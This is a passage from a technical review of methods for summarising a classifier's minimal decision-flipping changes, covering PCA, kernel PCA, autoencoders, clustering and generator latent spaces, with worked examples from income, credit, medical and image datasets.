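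Without centring, the first direction in the SVD of these rows is $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which corresponds to the squared radius, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$. It accounts for 50% of the total, and the other two directions account for 25% each. Computing these rows requires the original input as well as the flip, because the change in $x_1^2$ is $2x_1r_1 + r_1^2$, which depends on $x_1$. In polar coordinates, each row would be $(R - \rho,\ 0)$ and one direction would account for everything, but an analyst who knew to use polar coordinates would have little need for the analysis.

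Engineers have met the same problem with gradients. They call the directions in which a function changes most on average its active subspace. These directions are the leading eigenvectors of the function's average gradient outer product. *Basic Ideas and Tools for Projection-Based Model Reduction* (2019) states that a radially symmetric function has no lower-dimensional representation of this kind, and shows the method failing on 1,000 samples of such a function. *Active Manifolds* (2019), which proposes a nonlinear alternative, adds that restricting the search to flat subspaces can cause large errors for other functions too.

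*Kernel-based active subspaces with application to computational fluid dynamics parametric problems* (2020) keeps the linear algebra but first maps the inputs into a space of 1,000 nonlinear features. For a bowl-shaped function, the ordinary eigenvalues hardly decrease, while those from the kernel version drop sharply after the first, which suggests one dimension is enough. The mapping also reduced the approximation error by a factor of at least three. These results concern gradients of smooth functions rather than flips, but the solution is similar because the mapping uses each gradient together with the point where it was measured.

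### Kernel PCA, autoencoders and clustering

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary suggested, in one sentence of their 2019 paper, using nonlinear PCA or autoencoders to improve on PCA of the flip matrix. They did not test either, and it is hard to find anyone who has.

Kernel PCA is a common form of nonlinear PCA. It applies PCA to $\phi(r_i)$, a list of nonlinear functions of each flip, without having to compute the list. It needs only a kernel $k(r_i, r_j) = \phi(r_i)\cdot\phi(r_j)$, which measures how similar two flips are. The analyst fills a matrix $K$ with the kernel's value for every pair of flips, centres it, and solves

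$$K\alpha = \mu\alpha .$$

Each eigenvector $\alpha$ gives one component, and the score of flip $j$ on that component is $\sum_i \alpha_i K_{ij}$. As in ordinary PCA, the scores vary most on the first component. The matrix has a row and a column for every flip, so for the 32,561 training records in the Adult data it would hold about a billion numbers.

For the circular boundary with flips of length 1, the kernel $(r_i \cdot r_j)^2$ gives two components of equal variance, whose scores are proportional to $\cos 2\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$. Together they determine the angle up to a half turn, so opposite flips get the same scores. Kernel PCA therefore finds the curve on which the flips lie, but it doesn't show what the classifier uses.

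An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder $e$ compresses each flip into a short code, and the decoder $d$ tries to reconstruct the flip from it. Training minimises

$$\sum_i \|r_i - d(e(r_i))\|^2 .$$

If the encoder and decoder are both linear, the best code spans the same space as the leading principal components. Nonlinear networks can follow a curve, but if the flips form a circle, any continuous encoder that maps them to one number must give some pair of opposite flips the same code, and the decoder can't then reconstruct both. A code of two numbers avoids the problem but doesn't reduce the dimension, because the flips have only two features.

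Giving the autoencoder each input together with its flip would not isolate the radius either, because the network would have to store both the radius and the angle to reconstruct the row. The earlier calculation with squared features found the radius because it measured what changes between an input and its flip point, and the angle doesn't change.

Clustering divides the flips into groups. The standard method, k-means, chooses $k$ centres and assigns each flip to one of them to minimise the total squared distance between flips and their centres. It works well when a boundary has a few flat pieces. In the earlier example of a boundary with two normals, neither principal component matched either normal. If the flips have length 1 and all change the decision the same way, k-means with two clusters can recover both normals and the share of flips along each. If the flips go both ways, it needs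 four clusters, because it treats opposite flips as different. When the boundary is a circle, k-means divides the flips into wedges, and rotating all the wedges together gives an equally good answer.

Clustering is also the easiest of these methods to interpret, since the centre of each cluster is an average flip with one entry per feature. Kernel PCA gives each flip a score but no loadings for the features. To see what a high score means, the analyst can look for a flip that maps to a chosen point in the kernel's feature space, but an exact match may not exist. With an autoencoder, the analyst can change the code slightly and see how the decoded flip changes, which gives loadings that hold only near that code. The codes are also not unique, because a second autoencoder could stretch or bend them, undo the change in its decoder and reconstruct the flips equally well.

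A practical compromise is to compare the flips with the highest and lowest scores, feature by feature. The analyst should first check that the nonlinear method reconstructs held-out flips better than PCA with the same number of components. If it does not, the nonlinear method is harder to interpret and offers no benefit in return.

*Traversing the Subspace of Adversarial Patches* (2024) may be the published test closest to the 2019 suggestion. It fits both PCA and autoencoders to a set of adversarial patches. A patch is a small region of altered pixels, such as a printed sticker, that makes a network misclassify the image containing it. The patches are images in their own right, not the smallest changes that flip decisions on particular inputs, so even if they compress well, that would be little evidence that a flip matrix does too.

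Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also propose clustering the flip points and studying each cluster alongside nearby data to check whether the network has overfitted, but they say they have not investigated this. Unlike flip directions, flip points retain location, which the circular example showed to be necessary.

Location also matters when grouping people. *GLANCE* (2024) looks for a few actions that would change a classifier's decision for many people. It notes that dividing people into a few large clusters by their features and choosing one action per cluster gives actions that take too much effort or fail for too many people. It instead starts with many small clusters, finds several actions for the centre of each, and groups people by both their features and their actions.

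### Learning a few shared changes directly

Clustering flips takes two steps, because the analyst first finds a change for each input and then groups the changes. Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Perspectives*, object that this is inefficient and depends on the clustering settings. Their method learns the groups and the changes together. Input $x_n$ becomes

$$x'_n = x_n + k_n\, d_{c(n)},$$

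where $c(n)$ is the group of input $n$, $d_{c(n)}$ is the group's shared direction, and $k_n$ is a positive length specific to that input. In the SVD, each row is a mixture of all the directions, which have to be at right angles. Here, each row uses only one direction, and the directions can meet at any angle.

Gradient descent adjusts the directions, lengths and group memberships at once. The objective adds up the size of the changes and several penalties:

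- the largest applies when an input fails to reach the desired class;
- another applies when a changed input is less likely than the first quartile of the training data, according to a density model;
- two more push each input towards a single group and keep the number of groups small;
- a much weaker one discourages groups from having similar directions.

The search starts with as many directions as inputs, and the penalties reduce that number. A single direction gives a global explanation, while one direction per input gives ordinary counterfactuals.

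Furman and colleagues tested the method on six datasets, including the FICO credit data, with small neural networks as classifiers. On the credit data, all of these versions changed every decision:

| Method | Directions | Average distance | Plausibility score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One shared direction | 1 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Groups | 17 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Separate changes | One per person | 0.47 | 0.08 |
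| Basic counterfactual search | One per person | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The plausibility score comes from an isolation forest and is higher for more typical records. The group version did worse than the single direction on both distance and plausibility. This is surprising, because the group version allows everyone to be put in one group. The optimiser may have stopped at a poor solution, so an analyst should not assume that the 17 groups reflect 17 real parts of the boundary.

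The shared changes were also two to three times as long as those from the basic search, so they are poor estimates of the closest flips. They may still serve well as a short list of policies. In a separate example, Furman and colleagues limited the changes to five features that borrowers can act on, such as revolving debt, and obtained six groups. Some groups mainly needed more accounts in good standing, while others needed to reduce revolving debt.

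A shared direction can flip every accepted input even when no direction dominates, because each input can move a different distance along it. With the circular boundary, every input inside the circle crosses the boundary if it moves far enough in any direction. For $R = 2$, inputs at radius 1 need to travel between 1 and 3 units along the horizontal axis, compared with 1 unit along their own closest flips.

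### Decomposing changes inside the classifier

The other approach keeps linear methods but applies them in a latent space, meaning the internal coordinates of a trained network. Each layer of the classifier provides such a space. The later layers are good candidates because a classifier often ends with a linear step, which makes the boundary between two classes flat in the coordinates just before that step.

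Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, applied this idea to five image classifiers. They chose eight classes, including taxi, zebra and banana, and took 50 images of each. For every ordered pair of classes, they used three attacks to make each network mistake images of the first class for the second, which produced 42,000 attacked images. They also pasted a banana patch into the 400 originals. If $f_L(x)$ is the output of layer $L$, an input change $\delta$ causes the layer change

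$$\tilde\delta = f_L(x + \delta) - f_L(x).$$

They stacked these changes into a matrix and decomposed it with PCA. A layer in these networks has a set of channels at each position in a grid over the image, so each row of the matrix represents one position in one image, and each column represents a channel. Images with larger altered areas therefore contribute more to the components.

Two of the attacks take repeated gradient steps within a size limit and often reach almost complete confidence in the wrong class, far beyond the boundary. The third, the Carlini–Wagner attack, looks for the smallest perturbation that works, so its rows are the most like flips. These are the numbers of components needed for its changes in two of the networks:

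| Network | Channels in the layer | For 50% of the variance | For 90% of the variance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 1.3%, about 27 | 12.1%, about 248 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 10.4%, about 53 | 52.8%, about 270 |

Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that most of the information lies in a small subset of components. This fairly describes ResNet50, but in ResNet18 more than half of the components are needed to reach 90%. They also make no comparison with other changes in the same layer. Channels differ in how much they vary and often vary together, so the differences between two ordinary photographs might be just as concentrated.

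To test whether single components matter, they used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates the rows as sums of a few directions with no negative entries. NMF requires non-negative data, so they set every decrease in a channel to zero, which removed any information about what the attacks suppress. They then gradually added to the layer's original output only the part of each attacked image's change that lay along one of three components. In every case they show, at least one component raised the score of the attacker's class and lowered that of the original class, though more slowly than the full change did. Another component usually strengthened the original class. PCA components behaved similarly but had weaker effects.

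The components also seemed to depend more on the target class than on the original one. For attacks that made ResNet50 classify images from the seven other classes as taxis, about 40 of the 63 NMF components fell into two large groups with similar directions. Part of that similarity comes from the method, because vectors without negative entries cannot point in opposite directions. Two long random vectors with independent entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would have a cosine of about 0.75. Real NMF components often contain many values near zero, which lowers the cosine, but the comparison still needs a random baseline.

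### Directions in an image generator

A direction in a classifier layer is difficult to show as an image, since there may be no input that changes the layer's activations in exactly that direction. With an image generator, any change in the latent code produces an image, but the coordinates come from the generator, not the classifier.

Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, use a diffusion autoencoder, which represents an image as a code of 512 numbers for its main content and a noise map for fine details. They find a shared direction as follows:

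1. Encode one source image, then generate thousands of variants by randomly changing the code while keeping the noise map fixed.
2. Record the classifier's score for each variant and how different the variant looks from the source.
3. Train a small proxy network to predict both numbers from the code.
4. Combine the two predictions into a loss that is low when the score for the original class is low and the image has changed little.
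5. Compute the gradient of this loss at the source's code. The opposite of the gradient is the shared direction, which they call a g-direction.
6. For any other image, try 128 step sizes along that direction and keep the result with the lowest loss.

The method needs only the classifier's outputs and one source photograph. However, it requires thousands of calls to the classifier, because the loss kept improving until the proxy had about 8,000 training variants.

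The reported flip rate is the share of images whose decision changes. On two versions of a dataset of celebrity faces, a single direction flipped 96.0% to 97.5% of decisions about age and smiling. On chest X-rays, the rate was about 90% for three labels (fluid around the lungs, lung opacity and medical devices), 78.3% for partial lung collapse and 74.7% for lung lesions.

These rates show that one direction can work for many images, but not that it is the only one. Sobieski and Biecek repeated the age test with five source images. The flip rate stayed near 96.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, but the directions changed the faces in visibly different ways. As with the circle, many directions may cross the boundary when the step size can vary. An auditor who ran the method once could mistake one of several possible changes for the classifier's main criterion.

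Further directions come from the eigenvectors of the proxy's Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives. Like principal components, these h-directions are at right angles to one another, but they describe how the loss curves around one source image instead of what many flips have in common. The best three for smiling had flip rates of 91.4%, 78.1% and 72.7%. For partial lung collapse, the best h-direction had a flip rate of 99.2%, compared with 78.3% for the g-direction, so the gradient doesn't always give the most effective direction.

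Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, compute a separate change for each image. Their method, Counterfactual Attacks, encodes the image as $z$, and a generator $G$ turns $z$ back into an image. To raise the classifier's score, the method repeats the step

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\nabla_z f(G(z)),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. To lower the score, it subtracts the gradient instead. For faces, they used the generator StyleGAN3 and stopped when the score reached 0.75, or 0.25 if it had started above one half. The method has no distance penalty to tune, but its endpoints lie beyond the boundary and may not be the closest ones.

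They summarise the changes through named attributes such as lipstick and facial hair. For each attribute $a$, they trained a logistic regression $g_a$ on the latent codes of 10,000 labelled images to predict whether the attribute is present. The global score for the attribute is the average of

$$s_i\,\big(g_a(x'_i) - g_a(x_i)\big),$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the classifier's score had to rise and −1 if it had to fall. The sign prevents changes in opposite directions from cancelling, so the result is like an average flip after the analyst has turned every flip to point the same way.

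They averaged 100 counterfactuals for each of three classifiers, which predict whether a face is young, attractive or male. Makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows shifted the predictions towards young, attractive and female, while facial hair shifted them towards male. These averages are easy to interpret, but they miss attributes that change in different directions for different people. If adding glasses made half the faces look older to the classifier and removing glasses made the other half look older, the average change for glasses would be zero. A decomposition without centring could still find such attributes.

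The four projects combine changes in different ways:

| Work | What it computes first | How it reaches a shared summary |
|---|---|---|
| Furman and colleagues | No separate flips | Optimises shared directions and groups together |
| Mikriukov and colleagues | An attack on each image | Decomposes the stacked layer changes |
| Sobieski and Biecek | Variants of one image | Uses derivatives of a proxy network |
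| Goldwasser and Hooker | A latent change for each image | Averages the changes in named attributes |

Only Mikriukov and colleagues decompose a stack of individual changes, and most of their attacks are not minimal. None of the four papers builds a direct equivalent of the flip matrix, which would involve encoding every image, finding the smallest change in its code that flips the decision, and applying the SVD to the stacked code changes.

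### How the generator shapes the result

A direction in a generator's latent space reflects both the classifier and the generator. To see how they combine, suppose that the generator is close to linear near a code $z$, and let $J$ be the matrix whose columns show how the image changes with each number in the code. If the classifier's score has gradient $w$ at the image, the smallest code change that flips the decision is proportional to $J^{\top}w$, and the image changes by a multiple of

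$$J J^{\top} w .$$

The generator therefore enlarges the changes that it can make easily and removes any part of $w$ that it cannot express.

If a linear generator reproduces the data from independent codes with unit variance, $JJ^{\top}$ equals the data's covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the latent flip is the same as the whitened flip described earlier. That flip raised the refused applicant's debt because income and debt were correlated in the data. If the analyst trained a second generator on people whose incomes and debts had the same spreads but no correlation, the flip would lower the debt instead, even though the classifier is the same.

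Image generators may also be unable to produce the changes a classifier is most sensitive to. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) argues that adversarial perturbations are roughly perpendicular to the image manifold, the curved surface near which natural images lie. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) reports that the main principal components of the training data contribute very little to adversarial perturbations. A generator mostly learns variation that is common in its training images, so its latent flips could miss these perturbations. Missing them is often desirable in an explanation meant for people, but not in an audit of how easily someone could manipulate the classifier.

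Sobieski and Biecek's own tests show how much the choice of generator matters. They applied the method to the same face dataset with two other generators, StyleGAN-XL and ALAE, and reported these results for the g-directions:

| Generator | Age: flip rate | Age: facial attributes changed | Smiling: flip rate | Smiling: facial attributes changed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Diffusion autoencoder | 96% | 4.5 | 97.5% | 2.8 |
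| StyleGAN-XL | 76% | 6.6 | 92% | 6.1 |
| ALAE | 71% | 5.8 | 98% | 5.8 |

They attribute the weaker results mainly to the other two generators' poorer image quality and reconstructions. The settings were chosen for the diffusion autoencoder, which may explain part of the gap. Either way, an auditor using ALAE would see about twice as many facial attributes change with the smile decision as one using the diffusion autoencoder.

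Sobieski and Biecek also used a generator trained only on faces to edit photographs of other things. The edits changed a classifier's decision from banjo to acoustic guitar for 88% of images and from cowboy hat to sombrero for 90%. They take this as evidence that the method works even when the generator's training data is unrepresentative. But a generator trained only on faces is unlikely to have learned what distinguishes a banjo from a guitar, so the result may instead show that a latent direction can flip most decisions without corresponding to a meaningful feature.

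Errors can enter before the search begins, because StyleGAN3 reconstructed some of Goldwasser and Hooker's images with a different profile, eyes or hair. A change that starts from such a reconstruction explains the decision about a somewhat different face. Their list of attributes also left out hair length. When one counterfactual for the gender classifier cut the hair short below the ears, none of the scores measured this change, and they suggest that wavy hair was the nearest substitute for hair length in the global results.

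An analyst can check for several of these problems. The classifier should give each reconstructed image the same decision as the original and a similar score, and the analyst should report how many images fail this test. Repeating the analysis with a generator trained on different data shows which directions depend on the generator. For a sample of images, the analyst can also compute the smallest pixel change that flips the decision and measure what share of its squared length lies in the column space of $J$. If the share is small, the latent components describe changes the generator can produce but omit most of that smallest change.

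## Reading the components as features

The analyst has to turn each component into a statement about the classifier. Published analyses usually name the two or three features with the largest loadings. This is a reasonable start, but it doesn't show how large the loadings are, how many flips fit the pattern of loadings, or whether the signs of the loadings mean anything.

### A reading procedure

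An analyst can read a component in five steps:

1. Choose its sign so that flips towards the decision of interest have positive projections on it.
2. List the largest loadings and their squares.
3. Convert the loadings to original units and multiply them by a typical projection.
4. Look at the examples whose flips project most strongly on the component.
5. Count how often each feature changes between the inputs and their flip points, and compare the counts with the loadings.

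The decomposition may return the invented lender's component as (−0.6, 0.8). The two refused applicants' flips have negative projections on it, −8 and −10, so the analyst reverses its sign to get (0.6, −0.8). A positive loading then means that increasing that feature moves an applicant towards approval.

This rule can fail after centring. Suppose half of a group's flips raise age by 3 and capital gains by 1, in scaled units, while the other half raise age by 1 and capital gains by 3. Subtracting the average flip, (2, 2), leaves (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the first component is (0.71, −0.71). An analyst might conclude that capital gains count against people, even though every flip raises both features. Without centring, the first direction is (0.71, 0.71) and accounts for 80% of the total. One sign of this problem is that half of the original flips project positively on the centred component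 and half negatively.

A component's squared loadings add up to one, so each square is a feature's share of the component. If the component were spread evenly over $d$ features, each loading would be $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.10 for a network with 107 inputs, so a loading of 0.12 would hardly stand out. The two main flip-point papers name the leading features of their tabular data but don't give the loadings, so a reader can't tell whether the first feature makes up half of the component or a twentieth.

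Multiplying each loading by its feature's scale converts it to original units. In the scaling that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used for the Adult data, one unit is a year of age, 1.2 hours of work a week, $2,000 of capital gains or $100 of capital losses, so equal loadings on these features describe very different changes. Multiplying the converted loadings by a typical projection then gives a change of realistic size. The lender's refused applicants have an average projection of 9, which corresponds to an increase of 5.4 in income and a decrease of 7.2 in debt.

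In the fourth step, ranking examples by the size of the projection $r_i \cdot v$ favours long flips, while ranking them by the cosine between $r_i$ and $v$ favours flips that lie mostly along $v$. The top examples by both measures are worth reading as whole records, not just for the features with large loadings. If even the highest cosines are low, no actual flip resembles the component.

Counting how often each feature changes corrects for another effect of squaring, which is that a few large changes can outweigh many small ones. Suppose 5 flips in 100 change one feature by 10, and the other 95 change a second feature by 1. The squared changes total 500 and 95, so the first feature dominates the uncentred component although the second changes 19 times as often. The analyst should count increases and decreases separately, and should count changes in numerical features only above a minimum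 size, because a solver leaves tiny changes in nearly all of them.

### Two networks for the same income data

The Adult data provide the fullest published readings. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's 2019 network had 107 inputs and 12 hidden layers, and the one in Yousefzadeh's 2020 audit had 88 inputs and six hidden layers. Both classified about 86% of the test records correctly. These features had the most prominent loadings in the first components:

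| Network and flips | Positive loadings | Negative loadings |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, low to high income | Master's degree, capital gains, private-sector job | Preschool as highest education, unpaid work, capital losses |
| 2019, training mistakes | Born in the United States, being a wife, capital gains | Being a husband, born in Cambodia, born in Ireland |
| 2020, low to high income, people born in Mexico | Higher education, capital gains, technical job | Never married, female, capital losses |
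| 2020, training mistakes | Age, weekly hours of work | Capital gains |

The two lists for mistakes share only capital gains, which loads positively in one and negatively in the other. A set of mistakes contains flips in both directions, so either component could be reversed and remain equally valid, and the change of sign is not evidence of disagreement. More importantly, country of birth and family role lead one list, while age and working hours lead the other.

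Some of this probably comes from how the two networks received their inputs. The 2019 network received education twice, as a number of years and as a set of categories, but the 2020 network received only the number of years. In the 2019 scaling, changing education by one year moved the input 5 units, whereas any change of category moved it 1.41 units. Replacing a primary education with a master's degree was therefore as small a change as adding 0.28 years of schooling, which helps to explain why a degree leads the 2019 list for flips to high income.

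The networks also made their own mistakes, and two networks with the same accuracy can place the boundary differently. Each component describes one trained network with one coding of the data, not what makes income hard to predict in general.

The change counts show a clear gender asymmetry, even though gender is not among the leading features in the component's 2019 loadings. Among people with low incomes, 11% had a closest flip point that changed their gender from female to male, and only 0.2% had one that changed it from male to female. The 11% is a share of the whole group, so if women made up 40% of it, more than a quarter of them would have a male flip point.

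The 2020 audit found that the counts and the component mostly agreed for low-income people born in Mexico. Occupation changed most often to technical work, family status changed most often to married and away from never married, and the numerical features that changed most often were years of education and capital gains. All of these match leading loadings. Capital losses appear only in the component, so a few large changes may account for that loading.

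### Why PCA and pivoted QR disagree on FICO

On the FICO credit data, Yousefzadeh applied both methods to a network with 20 features and five hidden layers. For flips from bad to good risk, they gave these leading features:

| Pivoted QR | First principal component |
|---|---|
| Average age of accounts | Percentage of accounts never delinquent (positive) |
| Credit inquiries in the last six months | Percentage of accounts with a balance (positive) |
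| Bank accounts close to their limit | Worst delinquency ever (negative) |
| | Months since the last delinquency (negative) |

For flips from good to bad, pivoted QR gave the same first two features, followed by the revolving debt burden.

An invented matrix with seven features shows how both lists can be correct. Suppose there are four flips. Three of them each change a single feature by 5, a different one each time, and the fourth changes the remaining four features by 4 each:

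$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 5&0&0&0&0&0&0 \\ 0&5&0&0&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&5&0&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&4&4&4&4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Pivoted QR ranks the first three features highest. Each of their columns has length 5, or a squared length of 25. The last four features change together, and their squared lengths add up to 64. The first direction in the SVD without centring therefore has a loading of 0.5 on each of those four features and zero on the first three, and it accounts for 46% of the total squared length.

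Centring could have the same effect. If almost everyone needed their average account age to be about 20 months higher, centring would remove most of that column. Computing the column lengths, the average flip and the uncentred direction would show which explanation applies to FICO. Yousefzadeh also mentions an interpretable model that other researchers built for these data. Its influential features include the percentage of accounts never delinquent, which ranks first on the PCA list, and the average age of accounts, which ranks first on the QR list.

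Neither list describes every person. Of the five features that change in the flip for the first FICO record, the QR list and the PCA list each include only one.

### Cell measurements and ships

The breast cancer dataset has 569 samples with 30 measurements each. For flips from benign to malignant, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found that the standard errors of radius and texture were most prominent in the first component. For flips from malignant to benign, the leading features were the standard error of texture and the "worst area", a measurement of the largest cell nuclei. The change that flipped one individual record, the first malignant one, was mainly in the standard errors of texture and fractal dimension.

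The standard error of texture is the most consistent finding because it appears in all three results, although the uneven scaling described earlier may have favoured it. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary suggest that a clinician could use such a list of features to judge the network and help to rescale the features. A clinician can say whether the listed features make medical sense, but a list that does could still misdescribe the network.

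The network for ships and aeroplanes had to be interpreted differently, because a single wavelet coefficient means little to a person. The flip matrices for the misclassified images had ranks of 170 or less in 2,304 dimensions, mostly because the network made so few mistakes. In the matrix for misclassified ships, 53% of the entries were zero.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary displayed the first component of this matrix as an image, kept the pixels with coefficients above 0.05, and looked at the same pixels in the misclassified photographs. In many of those photographs, these pixels contained the ship's prow. The researchers describe this as a vulnerability that deserves further investigation.

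The reading is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. They show some of the photographs without reporting how many of the mistakes fit the pattern. A component marks fixed positions in the frame, so if ships tend to appear in similar places, the marked pixels could cover the prow even if the network doesn't use it. For comparison, they could apply the same mask to correctly classified ships, and masks of the same size in other positions to the mistakes. As described, the cut-off also discards large negative coefficients, which contribute just as much to the flip.

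### Features that the flips leave out

The smallest change that flips a decision follows only the shortest path across the decision boundary, so a feature's loading does not necessarily measure how much the classifier relies on it.

In the FICO audit, pivoted QR indicated that the external risk estimate, which combines several risk markers, had no influence in either direction, but the audit's report on the first person lists a change that uses it. If the percentage of accounts never delinquent rose to 100% and the external risk estimate fell from 55 to below 29.2, the network would reclassify the person as a good risk. No single feature could flip this decision, so the external risk estimate must have contributed. However, shorter changes are available using other features.

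With categorical data, searching for the smallest change can hide a feature completely. In the 2019 Adult network, pivoted QR indicated that a professional-school degree had no impact on flips to high income. All changes of education category were the same size, so the search would choose whichever one raised the score most. If that was always the change to a master's degree, the column for professional degrees would contain only zeros, even if a professional degree raised the score almost as much.

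Yousefzadeh's example shows how an audit that uses only unconstrained flips can miss an effect of race. The 2020 network gave a 25-year-old Black man with an eleventh-grade education a score of 0.9989 for low income. Changing only his race altered the score by at most 0.0007, and his closest flip left his race unchanged. When Yousefzadeh held the man's education fixed, the closest flip raised his age to 41.9 if he remained Black, but only to 32.4 if the record listed him as Asian. A matrix of unconstrained flips has a zero for race in this man's row, so an auditor needs constrained flips that hold likely substitutes fixed to find such effects.

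The method can also overstate the importance of redundant features. When O'Leary and Yousefzadeh trained a network on all 23 FICO features, the three redundant ones ranked highest in the changes that flipped its decisions, although they added little information.

### Components that mix separate changes

The leading features of the 2019 flips to high income may come from different people's flips, so the network may not have learned a single concept that unites them, such as professional success.

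Suppose 40% of flips change only feature A by 1, another 40% change only feature B by 1, and the remaining 20% change both. The average outer product is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose first eigenvector is (0.71, 0.71), with a share of 67%. The component gives both features equal weight, although four fifths of the flips change only one of them.

A table of how often each pair of leading features changes in the same flip would show whether a component is a mixture. If the pairs rarely change together, the analyst should describe the component as a mixture, or cluster the flips and read each cluster separately. The 2019 component for mistakes is an obvious candidate for this check because it combines country of birth, family role and capital gains, and no everyday concept covers all three.

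### Causes in the world

The FICO component for flips from bad to good points towards a more recent missed payment. This accurately describes how to change the network's output, but it is not evidence of what happens to a borrower who misses a payment.

A direction that makes sense is no better evidence of cause than one that doesn't. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary write that working hours and type of employer seem to have an obvious causal relationship with income, while the influence of race is questionable. That judgement comes from knowledge of the world, since the network uses all three as inputs to predict a label. Capital gains rank first in several of the Adult lists, but high income may lead to capital gains more than the reverse, because people who earn more have more money to invest.

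The decision boundary can lie where there are no data. Yousefzadeh's network for credit-card default predicted that one woman would miss her next payment. Changing only her current bill would flip the prediction if the bill fell from $3,913 to −$2,310,000. Nobody defaults on a bill of zero, but the network had not learned this because the training set had no such examples.

Interpreting even the sign of a loading requires outside knowledge. The FICO component has a negative loading on the worst delinquency ever, a coded category that the audit treated as a continuous number. To judge whether that sign makes sense, the auditor has to find out whether a higher code means a longer or shorter delay.

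### Correlated features and categories

Among the 2019 network's mistakes, being born in the United States had the largest loading, while Cambodia and Ireland had loadings of the opposite sign. Most people in these census records were born in the United States, so most flips that change the country probably start there and end in several other countries. As in the earlier technical-support example, the column that most of these flips share gets the largest loading. The size of that loading may reflect where people start, so it does not show that the network treats American birth as uniquely important.

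Preschool raises a different doubt, which is whether its prominence comes from the network or from the way the analysts scaled the columns. Few adults have preschool as their highest education, so few flips can move a person out of that category. Counting the flips that do would help show which explanation is right.

The search kept each categorical feature internally consistent but didn't require different features to agree, so a flip could add a master's degree without adding years of education. About 2.5% of the flip points for low-income people changed the family role from husband to wife, and according to Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, a third of these also changed the sex from female to male. That last figure is puzzling because it requires many women to be recorded as husbands. Whether or not it is correct, most of these flip points would describe men whose family role is wife. Yousefzadeh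 and O'Leary conclude that being male and being a wife both help a person to be classified as high-income. This may be true of the network, but the data can hardly have contained men recorded as wives.

Correlated numerical features need similar care. The area of a cell nucleus depends almost entirely on its radius, yet "worst area" can have the largest loading in a component where no radius measurement has a large one. Adding up the squared loadings of all the size measurements would show how much the network depends on size, whichever of them the flips change.

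### Meaningful and adversarial components

How easy a component is to name does not reliably show whether it describes a real difference between the classes or an adversarial change. The analyst can check by adding a typical multiple of the component to several inputs and inspecting the results.

The size of the change is the easiest thing to check. If the change in every feature is smaller than that feature's measurement error, no observer could reliably notice it. The analyst can then ask people to classify the altered inputs without telling them about the alteration. If people still choose the original class but the network switches to another, the component is adversarial for those inputs. For tabular data, which people can't judge by eye, the analyst can find real records close to the altered ones and see which class they belong to.

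A component can have a clear meaning and still show how to fool the network, as one dominated by race would. The flip for one high earner in the 2019 Adult data changed the person's race, but altering that entry wouldn't change what the person earns.

Finding similar components in different networks is also weak evidence that the components are meaningful. As *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* notes, researchers have repeatedly found that a perturbation that fools one network often fools another. Two networks could therefore have similar components and both be vulnerable to the same adversarial change.

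### Flips along the data's principal components

Another check compares the flips with the directions in which the data themselves vary. The analyst first applies PCA to the inputs instead of the flips, which gives directions $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ in order of how much the data vary along them, and then measures how much of the flips lies along each:

$$s_j = \frac{\sum_i (r_i \cdot p_j)^2}{\sum_i \|r_i\|^2}.$$

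The invented lender shows how much PCA of the flips can differ from PCA of the data. With the spreads and correlation assumed earlier for income and debt, the main direction in the data is about (0.92, 0.40) and accounts for 94% of the variance. All the flips lie along (0.6, −0.8), so PCA of the flips gives one component with a share of 100%. Only about 5% of the flips' squared length lies along the data's main direction.

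*On margin-based generalization prediction*, a doctoral thesis from 2024, made this kind of measurement for image classifiers. It used four sets of networks, trained on CIFAR10, CINIC10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and an augmented version of CIFAR10. From each set, it took the networks with the best, median and worst test accuracy, and computed flips for 10,000 images per network with a modified version of DeepFool. It reported these results:

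| Principal components of the data | Share of the data's variance | Share of the flips |
|---|---:|---|
| Top | 70% | Under about 1% |
| Middle | 29% | Most per component |
| Lowest | 1% | Usually 40% to 80% in total |

The three networks in each set mostly had similar profiles, but the worst network differed somewhat in three of the four sets. The thesis concludes that adversarial perturbations avoid the directions of highest variance.

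The thesis took the absolute value of each coefficient, divided it by the largest coefficient in the same flip, and added up the results. Compared with using squared lengths, this gives more weight to large numbers of small coefficients. If a flip had one coefficient of 1 and a hundred of 0.1, the small ones would make up 91% of the total by this measure but only half of the squared length. The 40% to 80% for the lowest components would therefore probably be lower with $s_j$.

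The small share for the top components also needs a comparison with chance. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 values, so 30 components are about 1% of the dimensions, and a random direction would have about 1% of its squared length along them. If the top group contained about 30 components, the result would show only that flips don't favour the directions of high variance, not that they avoid them. The peak among the middle components is harder to attribute to chance, since random directions would have no peak.

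The thesis also reports a search restricted to the leading components of the data. The changes it found were clearly visible, whereas the unrestricted search produced images that looked identical to the originals. In CIFAR10 photographs, the restricted changes blacked out important parts or altered the colours. In pictures of clothing, they added faint sleeves, and one pair of trousers gained the outline of a shoe as its class changed to ankle boot. The two searches did not always end in the same class.

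Distances from the restricted search also predicted test accuracy much better. On a standard set of eight prediction tasks, the average score rose from 5.70 to 28.13, where a higher score means the distances carry more information about which networks generalise well. This supports using the data's leading components to look for changes that people can recognise. But the restricted search no longer finds the smallest change that would flip the network's decision.

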